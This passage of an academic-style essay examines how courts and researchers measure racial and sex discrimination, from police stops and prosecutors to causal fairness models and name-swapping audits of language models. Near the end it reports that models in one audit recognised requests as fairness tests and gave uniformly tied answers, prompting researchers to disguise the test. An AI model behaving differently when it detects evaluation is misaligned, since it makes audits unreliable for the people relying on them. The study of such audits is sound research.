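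Greiner and Rubin's fix would exclude such controls, since a driver may be surly because the deputy was, and the deputy writes the report. The judge's concern also has some basis, since one driver may really have been drunk and the other sober. But even with a perfect record of each stop, the court would have to decide whether a deputy may ticket one speeding driver and let another go because the first was rude.

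In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), the plaintiffs successfully challenged the police practice of stopping and frisking pedestrians by controlling for nearly everything other than race. Their expert found more stops in areas with more black and Hispanic residents, even after adjusting for crime. He also adjusted for unemployment and vacant housing, although Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the police ever consulted those figures. The plaintiffs argued that if race still predicted stops after these adjustments, nothing else could explain the disparity. Kohler-Hausmann warns that if the police behaved in exactly the same way in a more segregated city, the plaintiffs might lose because there would be no comparable white and black neighbourhoods.

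The city's experts proposed a different benchmark based on how often victims described their attackers as black, white or Hispanic. They assumed that unbiased officers would stop people in the same racial proportions. Under this benchmark, a pedestrian's risk of being stopped depends on what other members of his group have reportedly done. That may be defensible, but only on moral grounds. Kohler-Hausmann adds that courts use such figures inconsistently. They treat the link between race and crime as essential context when deciding whether a policy has a discriminatory effect, but as irrelevant when deciding whether officials who knew about the link intended to discriminate.

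The demand for similarly situated people can also block a discrimination claim before defendants can gather evidence for it. In a stash-house sting, undercover agents or informants recruit people to rob a store of drugs that does not exist, and then arrest them. Across 18 such cases in the Southern District of New York, none of the 95 defendants was white. The defendants asked to see how the agents had picked their targets. The judge refused, partly because they had not identified any white person who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers but had not been targeted. He also noted that fellow suspects, not informants, had recruited 76 of the 95. That is a fair reason to doubt that the agents chose everyone by race, but a much weaker reason to refuse the request, since the agents' records were the obvious place to find out whom they had passed over.

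In a similar case in Chicago, the government's expert said that a proper comparison would have to hold constant even people's willingness to take part in such a robbery. The judge wanted the stings consigned to "the dark corridors of our past", but the court found no suitable group of white people for comparison and let the prosecutions go ahead.

### Which decision to study

Audit studies and the Alamance regressions measure only what happens once a decision-maker meets somebody. Suppose every officer in a city stops one in ten of the pedestrians they meet, whatever the pedestrian's race, but commanders send nine in ten patrols to black neighbourhoods. A study of encounters would find no racial difference in stop rates, even though people in black neighbourhoods would be stopped far more often than people elsewhere.

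The perceived-race fix does not work for the commanders' decision, because commanders always know who lives where. The plaintiffs in *Floyd* therefore did not rely on the prejudices of individual officers in a force of about 36,000. Kohler-Hausmann thinks some of their best evidence concerned how the department allocated officers and used the number of stops to judge the performance of officers and precinct commanders.

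Kohler-Hausmann's clearest example of what a narrower comparison misses is Project Exile, a programme that moved gun cases in Virginia from state to federal court, where sentences were much longer. About 90 percent of the defendants were black. The move also replaced a jury pool that was about 75 percent African-American with one that was about 10 percent, and a prosecutor had said that one goal was to avoid "Richmond juries". A court still rejected one defendant's challenge because he could not point to similarly situated white defendants who had stayed in state court. But the programme operated in cities with a lot of violent crime, which were also heavily black, so the choice of cities had already excluded most of the white defendants he might have named.

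Experimenters can partly address this by treating an organisation as the decision-maker. Kline and colleagues sent each company enough applications to compare companies with one another, and found that the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. They identified 23 companies as discriminating. These results are more useful to a regulator than a national average, but they cover only the first response to an application. Researchers would have to look at how those companies recruit to explain why they differ from the rest.

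### Is perceived race a well-defined cause?

Defenders of causal methods can concede a good deal of this and still think that audit studies measure an effect of race. Weinberger argues that experimenters manipulate neither race nor somebody's perception of it, but a signal. Write C for the category, S for the signal and Y for the outcome:

C → S → Y

An ordinary intervention on the name (S) would cut it off from race (C), and an employer could learn nothing about race from a name unconnected to it. The experimenter instead gives a black applicant's résumé a name he might have had if he were white. Weinberger compares this to the art market. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but one can list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The label affects the price only because buyers care about authenticity, so the experiment reveals an effect of authenticity.

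Weinberger would run a test on Kohler-Hausmann's island of Royals by lending a non-Royal a cape and stick. He grants that this would not explain why Royals have their privileges or show whether the arrangement is wrong. But it would be a good way to find out whether people treat Royals and non-Royals differently on the pavement, and he doesn't see how one could do without such tests. Someone's complaint of racial discrimination is much weaker if he would have been treated the same had he been of another race.

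Signals can also help in studying traffic stops. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared stops by day with stops at night, when officers can hardly see who is driving. If black drivers make up a larger share of the stops by day, officers are probably acting on what they see. This comparison avoids some of the argument over controls, provided that the same sort of people drive in the same way at both times.

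Weinberger admits that the method has limits. After the 2016 presidential debates, academics staged a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's lines and gestures and a woman performed Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than Clinton herself and wondered why he smiled so much. Perhaps a fair test would have had him smile less, but then the experimenter might also have to change every other gesture that people read differently in a man. Weinberger thinks the causal question no longer has a clear meaning once the list of changes is endless. Résumé studies avoid this problem because employers see so little of the applicant. He also accepts that leaving qualifications out of the test rests on a normative assumption that employers may consider them.

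Rose, who helped run the large résumé study, wants economists to adopt the constructivist view. In his model, a decision-maker observes a person's characteristics X and forms an impression of the person's race, r(X), a number between 0 and 1. The trouble is that the same characteristics can affect the decision both directly and through r(X). A prison record may affect whether a judge grants bail and also how black the defendant seems to him.

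Rose proposes two ways to address this problem. A researcher can look for what he calls a racial instrument, something that changes the impression of race and should not otherwise matter, as a name is supposed to do on a résumé. Or she can state what ought to matter and hold that equal. One study of the Florida Highway Patrol compared drivers caught at the same speed and found officers less likely to reduce the penalty for minority drivers. Rose acknowledges that this comparison depends on a judgment that equally fast drivers ought to face equal penalties. He keeps the economist's tools but accepts Kohler-Hausmann's point that using them requires a normative judgment.

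Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct their argument about the prosecutor's file at researchers who make no such admission. In studies of prosecutors, these researchers define the effect of perceived race as

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

Here E is an average over cases, Y is the decision to charge, D is the race the prosecutor perceives (black or white), and X is everything else in the file. The researchers say this quantity is also what lawyers call disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected status.

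Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that anyone who wants to estimate the quantity must first say what a perception of race contains. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman waving a stick and muttering, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without. People see the woman with the hat and warts casting a spell, and the woman without them talking to herself. If the hat and warts conveyed only that the woman belonged to a certain category, both audiences would see the same act.

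They then argue that race works more like witchhood than like a neutral label. In experiments they cite, people were more likely to call a push violent when a black man did the pushing, and distinctively black names led people to form beliefs about income and criminal records. So X does not keep the same meaning when D changes. A prosecutor who believes that black people run a higher risk of arrest will find a clean record surprising in a black arrestee and ordinary in a white one. Similarly, if the file says that the police arrested both men in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn, the white man will seem out of place, so matching the files on location makes the men differ in another way.

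The researcher therefore needs a view about fair treatment to decide in what ways two arrestees should be alike. She also cannot set aside earlier police discrimination as someone else's responsibility, because it helped shape what prosecutors now believe when they see a black arrestee.

One study they discuss found that prosecutors charged black and white arrestees with similar files at similar rates, and the researchers concluded that perceived race had little effect. Another found that prosecutors charged white people arrested for misdemeanours more often than black people with the same recorded history. On the usual reading, that is discrimination against white people. But a prosecutor might reason that the police arrest black people on weaker grounds, so the same number of arrests is weaker evidence about a black person's conduct. We cannot determine from the difference in charging rates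 whether this reasoning is permissible.

The argument undermines experiments less than it may seem to. If a researcher changes only the name on a file and assigns the files at random, the difference in charging rates is a well-defined effect of changing the name. This holds even though the name also alters how prosecutors read the rest of the file, because that is part of how the name has its effect. But the researcher cannot claim that prosecutors perceived two otherwise identical people, or that the difference in rates alone shows a wrong.

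Weinberger can therefore still measure how much a signal changes a decision, at least where the decision-maker has little other information. Rose can measure the impression of race itself by asking people how they classify a name or a voice, and check whether that impression fades as controls are added. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also treat the content of racial perception as an empirical question. A researcher could ask prosecutors what they infer from a clean record or an arrest in Brownsville, and whether their answers change with the arrestee's race. She would then know which inferences she has to defend or condemn before she calls a gap in charging rates discrimination.

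## Auditing algorithms

An auditor can run an algorithm thousands of times and change any input she likes, but she has to decide which inputs to change. Computer scientists have written mathematical rules for that decision. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that these rules rest on a mistaken idea of what a sex or a race is.

### Sex as a node in a diagram

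Researchers have proposed many statistical definitions of a fair algorithm, such as equal error rates for men and women, but data alone cannot show which to prefer. Some therefore start with a causal diagram of the kind developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each trait is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would change the second.

A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women, but within departments the gap vanished. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Two invented departments reproduce the totals:

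| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Admission rate for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 600 | 375 | 60% |
| History | 400 | 625 | 20% |

These departments admit 440 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women. Pearl's diagram has an arrow from sex (S) to department (D), and arrows from both to admission (A):

D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

The researcher finds the direct effect of sex by imagining that everyone applies to the mathematics department and that only the sex on the application form changes. Here the direct effect is zero, and the whole nine-point gap comes from the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe Pearl as equating the direct effect with intentional discrimination, so on his view these departments would not have intentionally discriminated.

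Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is stricter. It requires an algorithm to make the same decision about a person as it would have made had that person belonged to another group, with all the knock-on changes to other traits. If A is now the protected trait, X the person's other traits and Ŷ the decision, then

P(Ŷ(A = a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A = a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

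A woman who applied to history might have applied to mathematics had she been a man, so the invented university could fail this test. With path-specific methods, the researcher marks each route from sex to the outcome as fair or unfair and counts only the effects along unfair routes. The nine points therefore count only if the researcher marks the choice of department as unfair.

### Why modularity fails

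All these calculations assume modularity, which means a researcher can change one part of the diagram while the other parts work as before. For example, she can replace the equation for D, so that women apply to mathematics as often as men, without changing the equation for A.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann first test the modularity assumption on religion. A causal diagram might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. If modularity held, a researcher could send every Catholic to synagogue on Saturdays instead and still treat "Catholic" as the same cause of everything else. But Mass and the papacy are part of what Catholicism is. A particular Catholic may skip Mass and reject the Pope without changing what Catholicism is, but a Church that abolished both Mass and the papacy would be a different religion.

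They think sex works the same way. They call mathematics "a male-y thing" because more men apply to study it and people associate it with men. These facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society, not separate effects of a trait called sex. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, an admissions officer would no longer see the same thing in a woman's application. Calculating how he would treat her in that world is therefore little help in judging whether he discriminates in this one.

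This objection is strong against diagrams whose interventions would rearrange a whole society, but weaker against small experiments. Changing the sex on one application doesn't alter what anyone thinks of mathematics, so an auditor can reasonably assume that the admissions office will keep working as before. She would learn how the office responds to that change, but not whether the response is wrong.

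Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree with Pearl that researchers should state their theories openly, but they propose a different kind of diagram. It would show which practices and beliefs make up a category, and researchers would ask how the category's meaning would change if one of these changed. At Berkeley, an auditor with such a diagram could ask whether it is acceptable for the university to give fewer places per applicant to the departments that women are encouraged to enter, a question that an analysis of the direct effect leaves out. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't draw a full diagram for sex or settle how to decide what belongs in one, so two auditors could easily produce different diagrams and would then have to argue about them.

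### Comparing a woman with the man she would have been

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, try to turn Kohler-Hausmann's criticism into a procedure. They take their motto, "fairness given the difference", from a remark she made at a 2021 workshop. In ordinary situation testing, an auditor compares a woman who was refused a loan with men who have similar salaries and savings. Alvarez and Ruggieri object that this ignores the effect of sex on salaries and savings. Their procedure works as follows:

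1. Write equations for how sex affects each trait the bank considers.
2. Use them to work out the part of the woman's salary and savings that sex does not explain, and hold that part fixed.
3. Switch her sex to male and recalculate her salary and savings.
4. Find the k women most like her as she is, and the k men most like her recalculated self.
5. Subtract the men's rejection rate from the women's. A difference above a chosen threshold, usually zero, is possible discrimination, and a confidence interval shows whether it could easily be chance.

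In one example, a woman earning $35,000 would, as a man, earn $50,796 and have $13,852 in the bank. The bank lends only if salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. His total would be $120,056, so the bank would reject him too, and the method would give her no case. Other women would have a case, since in simulated data on 5,000 applicants the bank rejected 60.9 percent of women but would have rejected only 38.7 percent had they been men. With groups of 50, the method flagged 20 percent of the women, while ordinary situation testing flagged 5 percent.

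In a longer paper of the same title, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) used real grades and test scores from 21,790 law school applicants, with an admission rule they invented, based on Yale's entry standards. With groups of 50, their method flagged 337 non-white applicants, and the ordinary one 61. After they excluded results that could easily be chance, 323 and 45 remained. The difference was much smaller for women, at 253 against 229. Their method flagged 20 non-white women when these women had to show race and sex discrimination separately, and 148 when the researchers treated "non-white woman" as its own category.

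Nobody knows the true number of cases, so the higher counts do not show that the method is more accurate. In the loan example, the researchers themselves built the disadvantage into the data. They acknowledge that looking for this kind of discrimination in a society already known to be biased "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy", and they present their results only as initial evidence that a court would have to weigh.

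Alvarez and Ruggieri concede Kohler-Hausmann's point that holding everything else equal ignores what the category has done to people's lives. But they keep modularity, still treating sex as a node that a researcher can switch and using equations to work out what follows. They reply that critics overlook how well such equations can model the effects of a change in sex on other traits, provided the equations are right. They also say that the people involved have to agree on the equations, since there may be no single true set.

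The user must then decide how much of a woman's low salary to attribute to her sex, and whether the bank may act on the salary anyway. She will have to repay the loan from $35,000, not $50,796, and Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that a bank might successfully defend its rule on that ground.

### Race at two levels

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, argue that a causal model can represent a socially constructed category without breaking modularity. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at red things. Nobody can turn a crimson object blue without also changing its shade, so "red" and "crimson" cannot be separate causes of the pecking in one diagram. But a researcher can draw one diagram for shades and another for colours, with a rule matching crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The two diagrams are consistent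 if changing the shade and then translating to colours gives the same result as translating first and then changing the colour.

Race is like "red" in this scheme. The lower diagram contains whatever makes up a person's race, such as appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and neighbourhood, and the matching rule states how these add up to a race. Modularity has to hold within each diagram but not between them. A study that swaps names on a résumé then measures an effect of race if

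P(callback | do(Race 1)) − P(callback | do(Race 2)) = P(callback | do(Résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(Résumé 2))

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value herself. The two sides are equal only if different ways of changing race have much the same effect. Replacing Greg with Jamal may not affect employers in the same way as replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically black university. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether race is consistent enough across settings to count as a cause, and say that more data would go a long way towards answering this.

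They agree with Kohler-Hausmann that no purely factual boundary separates a social category from its surroundings, so the user of their model must decide which people deserve similar treatment. In the experiment where a man and a woman both apply for jobs in skirts, an auditor can accept that clothing is part of gender and still keep the skirts the same, because she thinks employers owe a man in a skirt the same offers as a woman in one.

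Mossé and colleagues also offer a causal version of the question that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want auditors to ask. Suppose Oona isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask whether she would be allowed to watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different norms about childhood. Similarly, one can ask how an employer would have treated someone of another race, or how he would have treated the same person if race meant something else.

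Mossé and colleagues give a good answer to the claim that social construction rules out causal models. But they don't answer Kohler-Hausmann's main claim, because they say only that direct discrimination requires race to have caused worse treatment, not that such a cause is enough. Their matching rule also looks a lot like the diagram of constituents that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann asked for.

### Swapping names for a language model

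Most audits of language models copy the résumé experiment instead of using either of these methods. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicants. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one.

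GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although the two smallest gaps are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. They conclude that a preference in either direction "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment".

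Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not discuss language models in their paper on machine learning, but under Kohler-Hausmann's view of discrimination, Gao and colleagues would need to explain what the names in this audit signal. They took the names from earlier experiments on employers, and a model may associate a name with poverty or a region as well as with race. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, acknowledge that their name-swapping design cannot separate race from social class. Auditors could at least ask each model what it infers from a name.

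Courts can be demanding about such evidence. Kohler-Hausmann recounts that the judge in the Alamance County case excluded a study in which two observers had identified Hispanic drivers by sight, because nobody had said what standard the observers used.

The researchers would also have to say which differences between applicants a model may consider. Gao and colleagues give both applicants the same education, so a model can pass their test while favouring graduates of expensive colleges, whatever the effect on black applicants as a group. If a model favours the black applicant, its one-word answer does not show whether it is adding a bonus for race or reading the record in context, the same problem as in the example of the admissions officer with two files.

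Finally, they would have to defend equal scores as the right standard. This is easy enough for an ordinary entry-level job, but harder where people disagree about whether an employer may try to offset past exclusion. Gao and colleagues state their standard without arguing for it, which is common in the field. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They point out that US law sometimes requires attention to such differences. A shop that bans headgear may turn away an applicant in a baseball cap but may have to make an exception for a hijab. They argue that any test of how models ought to behave should state the values behind it, which is close to what Kohler-Hausmann asks of auditors.

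Vohra and Ravikiran found less of a gap to interpret. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, one of which had favoured black names in Gao and colleagues' audit. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference that survived correction for multiple tests. When they asked models to rank four identical applications under different names, the result was a tie every time, and applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood also tied. When the researchers asked afterwards what the request was for, the usual answer was a test of fairness or bias.

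Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by also varying the quality of the applications. The disguise worked fairly well, since models rarely identified the task as a fairness test without being prompted. But an auditor who varies quality has to decide what makes one application better than another, and that is another judgment about which differences should be allowed to count.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

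Even an algorithm that ignores names may use a neutral-looking rule that burdens one group more than another. US law calls this disparate impact, and in employment cases the employer can defend the rule by showing that the job requires it. Causal diagrams seem to separate disparate impact neatly from disparate treatment. In a diagram of Berkeley's admissions, the arrow from sex to admission would be disparate treatment, and the path through choice of department would be disparate impact.

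Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that causation can separate intentional discrimination from disparate impact. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, which is unfair but has no more social significance than a dislike of freckles. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and well-paid work, rejecting them would become the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, although the direct effect of earlobes on admission would not have changed. Only the indirect causal paths would be new, so the direct effect gets its special wrongness from them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the traditional grounds for the distinction fail.

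There may still be other grounds for a distinction. An employer who sets a height requirement to keep women out deserves more blame than one who sets the same requirement without thinking about women, and the law can treat the two differently. But that difference lies in the employer's state of mind. A lending formula has none, so a court would have to look at the people who chose it or kept using it after learning of its effects.

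The distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact now matters more because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. Executive Order 14281, which President Donald Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under such regulations, so enforcement depended on federal agencies.

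Neither step repealed the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII, the employment statute, in 1991, and workers can still sue under it. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against black, female and older applicants.

Where only disparate treatment remains, much depends on what counts as treating someone differently because of sex or race. The bank in Alvarez and Ruggieri's example never sees an applicant's sex, so it cannot commit disparate treatment under the diagram's definition. On Kohler-Hausmann's view, a plaintiff could argue that low pay is part of what it is to be a woman in that society, and that the bank acts on sex when it acts on pay. She would still have to show that the bank owes her something other than a decision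 based on her actual income.

Opponents of disparate-impact liability could use the same reasoning. According to the executive order, such liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. If acting on the constituents of race is acting on race, then an employer who drops a test because too few black applicants pass it is also acting on race. Whether he wrongs the applicants who did pass depends on what he owes them, which can't be determined from a causal diagram.
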